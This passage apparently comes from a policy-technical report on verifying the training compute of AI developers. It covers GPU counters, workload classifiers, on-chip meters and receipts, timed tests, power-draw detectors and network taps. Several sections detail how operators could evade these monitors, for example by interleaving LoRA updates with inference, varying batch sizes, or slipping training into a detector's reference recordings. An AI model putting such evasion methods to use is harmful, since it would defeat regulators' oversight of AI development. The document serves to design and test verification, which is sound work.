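A training job might easily show GPU utilisation near 100% while achieving 40% of the peak rate. In the example of 500 servers with eight H100s each, using 100% in the formula instead of 40% would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.23 × 10^25. A verifier should ask which measurement a utilisation figure came from.

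Tensor activity gives a better estimate:

FLOP ≈ A × R × t

A is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active, R is their rate when fully active at the chip's actual clock speed, and t is the time in seconds. R also depends on the number format. GPM separates integer, double-precision and half-precision tensor work, but Wassermann and colleagues list no separate entry for 8-bit floating-point formats. The verifier may therefore have to rely on the developer to report the format, and a different format can change the total by a factor of two. The result also includes any recomputation, which the developer may not have to report.

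Nvidia's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, can read more detailed counters for each kernel. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that used it and added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. This is acceptable for checking a short sample of a job, but not for monitoring all of a three-month training run.

### How accurate the percentages are

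Wassermann and colleagues noticed that SM utilisation was sometimes higher than GPU utilisation, which should be impossible if both measure the same period in the same way. This happened because SM utilisation is a share of clock cycles, and a GPU slows its clock when idle, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one.

For example, a chip might work for half a period at 1,980 MHz and sit idle for the other half at 345 MHz. About 85% of its cycles then fall in the busy half, so SM utilisation could read 85% even though the chip was busy only half the time. Tensor activity seems to have the same problem.

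Wassermann and colleagues corrected for this with clock readings taken during the same period. They compared the results with Nsight Compute on a chemistry program and several benchmarks. The average error in SM utilisation was 28 percentage points before the correction and 2.3 afterwards. None of the programs was an AI training job. Training keeps the chips busy at a fairly steady speed, so the uncorrected error should be smaller, but a verifier should still ask for the clock readings.

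They also compared utilisation with energy use over four weeks on 52 servers, each with four H100s. The older GPU utilisation reading had a correlation of 0.79 with power, and SM utilisation had one of 0.95. An operator that reported idle SMs and high energy use for the same hours would therefore need to explain the discrepancy. This check catches faults and careless edits, but it is weaker against a determined operator because both readings reach the verifier through the same driver.

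### Whether the counters can be trusted

Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and cites a RAND report according to which the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory access, link traffic and power that chipmakers could adapt for governance. But Monfared and colleagues say a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. They state this as background, not as an experimental result.

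Both claims can be true. RAND's claim is about the counting circuits, which exist and may well be accurate. Monfared and colleagues warn about what happens to a count on its way out of the chip. Adapting the counters would mean protecting that route by having the chip keep a total that the host cannot reset and sign it with a key that the host cannot read.

Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest option and the weakest against a hostile operator, because chipmakers built them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's confidential computing mode keeps a job's data secret but does not guarantee an accurate account of the resources the job used.

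Some of the three kinds of interference are easier to notice than others. If readings are missing, the verifier can count the accelerator as fully active for that period. A reset may appear as a sudden drop in a running total. Forged readings leave no such trace, so the verifier can detect them only by comparing them with other evidence, such as a power meter outside the server or test computations like those Monfared and colleagues propose.

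### Telling training from other work

Some rules depend on whether an accelerator was used to train a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether basic telemetry can be used to detect training, even when someone is trying to disguise it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours international limits on AI development and so has an interest in showing that monitoring is feasible.

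They recorded nine readings once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the CPU. None of these reveals a model's code, data or parameters. The experiments comprised 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200:

- 867 training runs, of which 421 were disguised as something else
- 352 inference runs, in which a finished model answered requests or processed data
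- 185 other runs, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips

They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify 30-second stretches of readings. Across all the runs, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. If that false-alarm rate held elsewhere, a verifier watching 1,000 accelerators doing permitted work would have about 31 false alarms at any time. The verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

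When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier's accuracy on that model was still above 99% in every case. Accuracy was much lower, sometimes below 50%, when they trained the classifier on a single consumer GPU and tested it on data-centre chips.

### How well disguises worked

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise included changing the pattern of activity, imitating other kinds of work, mixing training with permitted work, and spreading training over several chips.

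In the first round, a classifier trained only on undisguised work did badly, detecting between 6% and 96% of the disguised training, depending on how it was disguised. Once trained on a method of disguise, it detected every example. But a real operator could invent a new method, so the more important test was to train the classifier on all but one family of methods and check whether it detected the remaining one.

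| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% accuracy |
| Unseen disguises, without knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% accuracy on average |
| Unseen disguises, including those designed with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% accuracy on average |
| Unseen disguises across several GPUs | At least 99.6% detected |
| Unseen disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% to 87% detected |

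In the hardest cases, the attacker knew exactly how the previous version of the classifier worked, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. These disguises succeeded against that version up to 94% of the time. The 43% to 87% range is for a retrained classifier on disguises of this type that it had not seen.

The high detection rate on several GPUs is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips that must constantly exchange data. But the largest tests used eight accelerators, and all the experiments together took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes per run. A frontier developer would have thousands of servers and months to improve its methods. The same two people also acted as both attackers and defenders, and they have invited others to try to defeat the classifier.

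Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage. Because of the backward pass, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A developer can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it. However, the nine readings do not show how much text the chip processed, so high energy use could also come from more inference. The classifier therefore has to rely on patterns in the other readings as well.

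The classifier does not estimate FLOP, and its categories differ from the legal ones. For example, generating private training data counts towards the EU total, but the classifier would not label it as training because it is inference. A verifier could use the classifier to look for undeclared training runs, but not to decide which accelerator-hours belong in the total.

### What the classifier needs from the hardware

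All these results assume that the readings are genuine. For a machine that its operator controls, Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware must prevent the operator from disabling the readings, altering them, or replacing them with invented ones. They list three components:

- a protected route for reading the counters, so that software on the server cannot change the values
- a signature on the readings, made with a key held in hardware and linked to a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot substitute or replay old readings
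- attestation of the monitoring program, so that the operator cannot swap in a version that never raises an alarm

They did not build or test any of these. Their experiments show what a verifier could learn from trustworthy readings, but not how to get such readings.

Their assumption about cloud customers is easier to meet, but it does not hold for every rented machine. They assume that a customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the hardware. The driver usually runs in the customer's virtual machine or, on a bare-metal server, in the customer's own operating system, so its readings pass through software the customer can change. The provider would need another way to get readings, such as the server's management controller, which can often read an accelerator's power and temperature directly.

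### Designs for a trusted meter

The simplest design keeps the meter on the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that measures its own activity in a protected area and signs the result with a key unique to that chip.

O'Gara and colleagues list quantities a designer could choose to count: uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. They cite the researcher James Petrie's argument that clock cycles are the best single choice because they are easy to count and harder to tamper with. But cycles give only an upper limit on FLOP, since the chip may do little arithmetic in many of them. For the 500 servers, either a cycle count or an independent provider's bill would show that the run used at most about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting several quantities would narrow the range and make inconsistencies easier to spot.

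A second processor could do the measuring instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, flexHEG, which places a small "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and everything else, where it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its signing key and can also disable the accelerator permanently.

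The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, which makes it easier for outsiders to examine. Its designers could also publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Ansari points out that it would be a single point of failure, and that no published work shows how much it would slow the accelerator's communication.

Licences would let a meter limit a chip's work as well as measure it. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator issues a signed digital licence for a fixed amount of work on one chip. The meter counts down as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its server processors, though for commercial reasons.

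A licence would also give the regulator its own record of each chip, whichever guest the chip was assigned to. Suppose each licence allowed 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so it would need four licences. The 500 servers would need 16,000, but a meter that covered only six accelerators per server could account for only 12,000. The other 4,000 licences would reveal the accelerators missing from the compute report, though not what they had been used for.

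### Carrying a FLOP total from chip to chip

Even with a meter on each chip, a verifier must still determine which chips contributed to a particular model. Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a "receipt" to each result, a signed record of the computation that produced it. When a chip sends a result to another chip, it sends the receipt too.

Adding up the receipts is harder than it sounds, because chips in a training run send results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid double counting by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

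1. Before the job starts, the operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears any earlier results from its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor creates a new identifier for the session and sets its own FLOP count to zero. The count rises as its accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its guarantee processor attaches its whole log, with one entry for every chip that could have contributed to the data.
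4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When a finished result leaves the cluster, a signed certificate lists the entries, and their sum is the total.

In one example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 FLOP and sends its result back.

| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
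|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives A's result | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total at chip A is 3,000 FLOP, which is correct. If each chip kept only a single running total, B would send back 3,000 and A would add it to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting the first 2,000 FLOP twice. With separate entries, A identifies its own count in the log and leaves it unchanged.

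The logs are small. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, while chips typically send each other gigabytes of data. At that rate, a log for the 4,000 accelerators in the 500 servers would take up roughly 120 kilobytes.

Receipts would account for accelerators hidden from a guest better than a meter inside the guest can. Suppose all 4,000 accelerators had guarantee processors, and the hypervisor gave two of the eight on each server to a second guest. Those two could contribute to the model only by sending their results, with their log entries attached, to the others. The hypervisor could block the data but could not remove the entries without detection. The model's final log would therefore list 4,000 accelerators and about 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP, while the first guest could see only 3,000 accelerators and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

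A separate, undeclared model trained on the hidden accelerators would have its own log, and the declared model's log would contain no evidence of it. To find that run, the verifier would have to ask for an account of every chip.

### What the receipts can miss

The total in a log can differ from the total the law requires. The logged total covers everything a chip did in the session that could have influenced the result, including recomputation and perhaps safety tests, which the Commission lets developers leave out. The log may also omit work whose results a chip never sends on. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate synthetic data, which the Commission's guidelines require developers to count.

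Data from outside the cluster is a larger problem, because it arrives without a log. The product of an earlier training run could enter as ordinary training data, and the total would then omit the computation used to make it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor record the amount and hash of all outside data. An auditor would then inspect samples and certify where the data came from. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, as long as the log included their running total.

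Alternatively, the system could accept only data that an auditor had seen some time earlier. Petrie and Aarne consider a system that stops each run at 10^26 FLOP and makes the developer wait three months before using the results in another run. Reaching 10^27 FLOP through successive runs would take at least 30 months. The delay would greatly slow the developer but would not give the verifier a correct total for the compute used.

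The scheme also takes each chip's own FLOP count as given. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could get this count from the performance counters, the instructions sent to the accelerator, or power use. If it relied on the existing counters, any error in them would carry over into the receipts. The guarantee processor could check the accelerator's work by repeating a random sample of its calculations. It would need enough computing power to keep up with one SM, which they put at 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

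### How close these designs are to use

Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These are the ratings most relevant to metering:

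| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and hardware records | Currently deployable |
| Distinguishing training from other work | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
| On-chip FLOP metering | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by flexHEG, including receipts | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |

Ansari based the ratings on published sources, so they may miss unpublished work at chip companies. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Newer evidence is already available for one of the ratings. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

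Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution from outside the chip, so it does not show that a tamper-resistant FLOP counter would work. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still described building the protective hardware as an open problem.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips have replaced older ones in frontier training. They had hoped to see flexHEG deployed by 2027, but on this estimate, a manufacturer that started when they published in April 2025 would complete the replacement between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

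### Cost

The extra circuits may need only a small share of a chip's transistors. Ansari describes a licensing design by Petrie that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

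For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. These figures are not estimates of what the system would cost. The enclosure could be the expensive part. O'Gara and colleagues warn that accelerators are difficult to seal in because they need intensive cooling. Operators also have to replace faulty parts regularly, which is harder in a sealed unit.

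### Chips already installed

New hardware does nothing about the accelerators already in data centres, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the number of these accelerators grows with every year of delay. Petrie and Aarne reply that frontier developers stop using old chips fairly quickly. They cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier training 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Chips would stay useful for longer if growth in computing power slowed.

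Another proposal is to retrofit existing servers, either by plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot or by replacing the network card with one that also does the guarantee processor's job. The network card is a promising place because data passing between servers has to go through it, so the card can inspect that data. But a card outside the accelerator is easier to bypass than a circuit inside it, and it might not see traffic that stays within one server. Seals and cameras could protect older servers until better enclosures are available.

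A firmware update would be faster still, since accelerators already contain small processors that manage the chip. The manufacturer would have to help, because the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The protection would also be limited by the chip's existing security.

### Trust in the manufacturer

Every design moves some trust from the operator to whoever makes the meter. Among threats from states, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain more serious than attacks on individual chips. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, but a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing could affect every chip in a production run.

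Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that experts can look for flaws and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to put processors from three manufacturers in each device and have them check the same work. If one disagreed, the device would follow the other two. This would make it harder for any one manufacturer to falsify a count, although Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that each extra processor is another part someone could use to sabotage the accelerator.

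Petrie and colleagues accept that rival states would not fully trust the first versions, because no international body would have supervised their production. A domestic regulator may need less assurance. It could start with a meter made by the accelerator's manufacturer, provided it asked what the manufacturer stands to gain if its customer's compute goes unreported, as it would ask of a cloud provider.

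## Measurements that do not rely on the operator's counters

Until accelerators can protect and sign their own counts, a verifier needs evidence that does not pass through the operator's software. It can send the accelerators timed problems to solve, measure the electricity they use, or record the data that servers send one another.

### Timed test computations

Monfared and colleagues propose sending a GPU problems whose answers the verifier can check with little computation. The verifier times each reply with its own clock and subtracts the usual network delay. If the GPU is also doing other work, it has less capacity left for the problem and the answer arrives late. They built four tests of this kind.

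The parallel search puzzle resembles cryptocurrency mining. The verifier sends a random number, and the GPU tries many inputs at once until one produces a hash below a target. If one input in a million meets the target, the GPU needs a million attempts on average. The verifier can infer little from one late answer, because solving times vary widely by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so even the average time over 300 answers has a standard error of about 6%.

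In the sequential puzzle, the GPU squares a very large number, divides the result by a fixed number, keeps the remainder and repeats the process with it. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores cannot shorten the chain of steps. The GPU works on many chains at once, 256 in one experiment. Solving times varied much less than in the search puzzle. However, the test runs on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units and responds mainly to work that competes for them.

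The matrix test uses the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in training. Multiplying two random 32,768 × 32,768 matrices takes 2 × 32,768³ ≈ 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or about 0.07 seconds at an H100's 16-bit peak. The verifier can check the result with a standard shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. Running this check five times takes about a two-thousandth of the arithmetic needed to repeat the multiplication.

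In the memory test, the verifier fills most of the GPU's own memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a hash that depends on this data and a new random number. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds.

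Other work on the GPU delayed the answers in all four tests. On an older T4 GPU, a language model that used 2 GB of memory slowed the search puzzle moderately, and one that used 9 GB slowed it more. On the H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix test. In the memory test, a model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in GPU memory beside the random data, so part of the data moved out and the answers came late. These models were answering requests, so the results do not show how a training run would affect the response times.

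In ten-minute comparisons, running the search, sequential and matrix tests continuously increased power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the language model running beside them. The memory test had little effect on power or speed because it runs only occasionally, but it occupies most of the memory the whole time. An H100 usually has 80 GB, so 60 GB of random data would leave little room for training. This test is therefore better for checking that a GPU is not running a large model than for monitoring a permitted training run.

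Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage, rather than full adversarial resistance or proofs". They did not set cut-off times for particular GPUs or work out how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. A late answer does not show what the GPU was doing or how many FLOP it performed.

The operator could also run the test on a different GPU. Tiny rounding differences in the result can identify the model of GPU that produced it, but not the individual chip, so the operator could substitute an idle H100 for a busy one. Testing every accelerator at the same time would make this harder, because the operator would need a spare for each busy chip.

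A test reaches only the devices that the operator presents. In the 500-server example, no test would reach the 1,000 accelerators hidden from the first guest, and they could even compute the responses to tests sent to some of the visible ones.

### Recognising training from a GPU's current

An electrical sensor can measure the current an accelerator draws without relying on the accelerator or its software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 to find out whether a verifier that owned the probe could tell training from other work. The probe is a coil that senses the magnetic field of the current in the cable.

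The study used 930 five-second recordings, each sampled 10 million times per second. They covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A random forest first classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was 97% accurate on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

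Training differs from inference mainly in the parameter update. When the program updates the model's parameters after the forward and backward passes, the current briefly drops because the chip spends much of this time waiting for memory. This drop does not happen in inference. Almost all of the useful signal is at low frequencies, so the probe can sample much more slowly. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples per second.

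Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods. The most successful used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They placed short LoRA updates between long stretches of inference, so an update took up only about 1% of a recording.

| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Detected without examples of disguises | Detected with examples of the other three disguises |
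|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update into small pieces | 28% to 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the job down | 39% to 42% | 74% to 92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48% to 56% | 80% to 100% | 99% to 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 34% to 69% | 30% to 74% | 48% to 88% |

An extra rule that looks for the brief drop in current raised detection of the LoRA disguise to between 98% and 100% in the last column. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule to add no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, so it could cause more false alarms on new ones. Their inference recordings covered only models reading text, not generating it, and all the recordings came from one GPU.

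### Looking for work the operator did not declare

A classifier built to detect training may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording measurements of the permitted work instead and flagging anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using the same type of probe on one H200 and sampling about 200,000 times a second.

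The 23.4 hours of recordings came from 62 runs. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson also recorded openly run training and training disguised in five ways:

- alternating training and inference in time slots
- running both at once as separate programs on the same GPU
- making the timing of training steps irregular
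- padding the training
- lowering the chip's power limit

The detector is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. A recording unlike the others takes few splits to separate, so it gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest only to five-second windows of declared work. He then set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings scored below it.

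The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, under every type of disguise, although the data used to build it included no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already active when the training began, and Kimpson counted these as detected.

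The continuous test covered only training and inference in alternating time slots. Running both at the same time is harder to detect, and Kimpson tested it only on separate windows from earlier recordings. The detector flagged every window, but one run's scores came very close to the threshold.

The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. It raised no false alarms during inference, but that part of the test lasted only 28 minutes, so the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 450 an hour across the 4,000 accelerators in the 500-server example, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

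An alarm means only that the GPU did something the operator had not declared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared scientific and other non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

### When the reference recording is wrong

This method depends on a good reference, meaning the recordings of declared work that the verifier uses to fit the detector and set its threshold. An incomplete reference is usually easy to notice. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of both sets of recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

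If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the reference, the detector can fail unnoticed. The threshold is set at the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed. Once training makes up about 5% of those windows, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores, and hidden training no longer exceeds it. Declared work also causes fewer alarms, so the monitor appears to be working well.

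A small amount of training in the recordings that set the detection threshold can hide a training run. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 28 minutes of these recordings reduced detection of one disguised run from 100% to zero. Training in the recordings used to fit the detector can also hide a run. When ordinary training made up 7% of those recordings, the detector missed another ordinary training run entirely.

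The same silent failure can happen by mistake. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, but those used to fit the detector did not. The detector therefore gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold. It missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

The verifier can catch this mistake by running some known training and checking that the detector flags it. The faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of windows of known training. But this check would not have caught the operator who added 90 seconds of training, because in that case the detector flagged more than 99% of openly run training and missed only the disguised run. The verifier needs test cases that resemble the best available disguises.

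Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and make sure no training takes place during it. The verifier should also record on several days, because a detector fitted to about four minutes from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

### How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

None of these detectors measures FLOP. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might try to estimate total FLOP from a power meter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation could run without making the total energy use look suspicious.

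They divide the energy a chip uses into three parts: declared work, hidden work and overhead such as idle power. The verifier sees only the sum. The energy for one operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers themselves, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. An operator can therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work:

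hidden operations ≤ (C × (r_max − r_min) + ΔE) / r_hidden

C is the number of declared operations, and r_max and r_min are the most and least energy each operation could use. ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On an Nvidia A100, declared 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule each. Hidden 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 × 10^12 operations per second. For each second:

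- Declared operations: 0.42 × 312 × 10^12 ≈ 1.31 × 10^14
- Energy the verifier cannot account for: 1.31 × 10^14 × 1.09 × 10^-12 + 41.2 ≈ 184 joules
- Hidden operations this could power: 184 / (0.51 × 10^-12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^14

In the worst case over all levels of declared work, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. It fits into the remaining 58% of the time because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast. The 1.16 figure assumes that the operator minimizes the energy used by the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy above what an honest operator could use.

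The limit falls if the verifier knows more:

| What the verifier knows | Largest possible hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model computations they measured | 7.1% |
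| Also that the chip was active the whole time | 5.9% |

These conditions are hard to meet. A verifier that reruns the work without knowing the original clock speed can only establish a limit of about 100%, and no method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use. The third row also assumes that the operator does not run operations that use less energy than the two examples. Multiplying zeros is useless to an operator, but some useful computation might still use less.

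Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the A100's own counter, which they could trust in their laboratory. A meter outside the server would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, making the overhead more uncertain. They give no limit for a group of accelerators, where an operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

### From one accelerator to a whole site

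A meter on a building's power supply cannot detect the brief drop in current that identifies a parameter update on one GPU, because it takes too few readings per second and the power equipment in between smooths out fast changes. It may detect a slower pattern, however. In a large training run, all the accelerators calculate together and then exchange results together, so power rises and falls with each training step, about once a second.

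This pattern is stronger when many accelerators work in step. The combined power swing of 4,000 synchronised accelerators is 4,000 times that of one, but would be only about 63 (√4,000) times as large if each varied independently. On a single A100, the pattern was only a few watts out of about 370, partly because the chip did not have to wait for others.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. It allows for gradual change because a slow or overheating chip can delay all the others and change the rhythm during the run.

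In simulated data centres where one large job used 90% of the power for computing, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of inference. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would remove most of the pattern, because each reading would cover about one complete cycle.

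A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day if the verifier judged each five-minute window separately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the scores over time and keep the chance of any false alarm at about 0.1% for the whole period. They tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only varying the amount of work in each training step defeated the detector often. The best version of this method hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of these runs over a day.

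This disguise made learning less efficient without slowing the accelerators. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, the best version needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The overhead could be different for a frontier model.

An operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each training step, so that the meter records a steady load. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the power grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the accelerators, or measure the batteries as well.

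The detector responds to any regular rhythm, including those produced by some kinds of inference. It is also designed for cases where the declared work is inference. In the 500-server example, the developer has declared a training run, so finding a training rhythm would not show that there are hidden accelerators. If hidden accelerators worked on the same run, they would follow the same rhythm.

The size of the load alone is even less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, which it concludes would not distinguish the site from other large electricity users. An operator could also generate its own power. Detecting the load's rhythm requires a faster meter than utilities normally use for billing.

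The evidence is much weaker for a rack or a site than for one GPU, because Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs and the site-level results come entirely from simulation. Even results from a single GPU may not carry over to new work. When Kimpson applied the two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings from the same type of GPU, one labelled all the prompt reading as training and the other missed a disguised training run completely.

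### Traffic between servers

In a common form of training, each group of accelerators processes different text and calculates gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. The groups combine their gradients before the next step, which produces regular bursts of network traffic. Measuring this traffic would show which servers worked together, when a job started and stopped, and roughly how many steps it completed.

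The size of the bursts also indicates the size of the model. For a dense model with 200 billion parameters, a full set of gradients in 16-bit format is about 400 GB. But the size of the gradients does not depend on how much text the accelerators have processed, so the bursts alone do not indicate the number of training tokens. If the developer also splits the model between servers, activations cross the network too, and their volume grows with the amount of text. Compressing the data or exchanging it less often would make all these estimates less reliable.

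Almost none of the training traffic is visible from outside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that gradients stay on the internal network, while external traffic consists mainly of occasional transfers such as downloads of training data. An operator can also disconnect the cluster from the internet. The verifier therefore needs taps (devices that copy traffic from a cable or switch) on the internal network.

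Recording all the network traffic would take a lot of storage. An H100 server commonly has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second, one for each accelerator. Together, the 4,000 ports in the example could send 200 terabytes per second at full speed. If they averaged a tenth of that, a complete recording of the 90-day run would take up about 156 million terabytes.

The taps could store hashes instead. One 32-byte hash for each megabyte would reduce the total to about 5 petabytes, which is practical for a cluster this size. The verifier could later choose a few moments at random, ask the operator for the data from those moments, and check it against the hashes. The operator could not store 156 exabytes either, so it would have to recreate the data by rerunning those parts of the training from a saved copy of the model. This works only if the training program produces exactly the same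 results each time, which large training programs often do not.

A simpler system would record only how much data each port sent and to which other port. This would take little storage and reveal less about the model. It could still show that a group of servers had worked together on something the operator had not declared.

In the example, training a separate model on the two hidden accelerators in each server would require sending data between servers, which the taps would record. But the taps would miss a small training run that stayed within one server, because its traffic would not reach them.

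Kimpson and colleagues list network taps among the methods that require trusting hardware the operator controls. A verifier could install its own taps, but the operator would still decide what the servers send, and encryption would hide everything except the volume, timing and destination of the traffic.

### Where the sensor has to be

The hypervisor cannot influence an external sensor, but a sensor in the wrong place can miss an accelerator, just as a meter inside a guest virtual machine can.

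| Method | Can it find an accelerator hidden from the guest? | What the placement must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Timed tests | No | The answer comes from the accelerator under test, not from an identical one elsewhere. |
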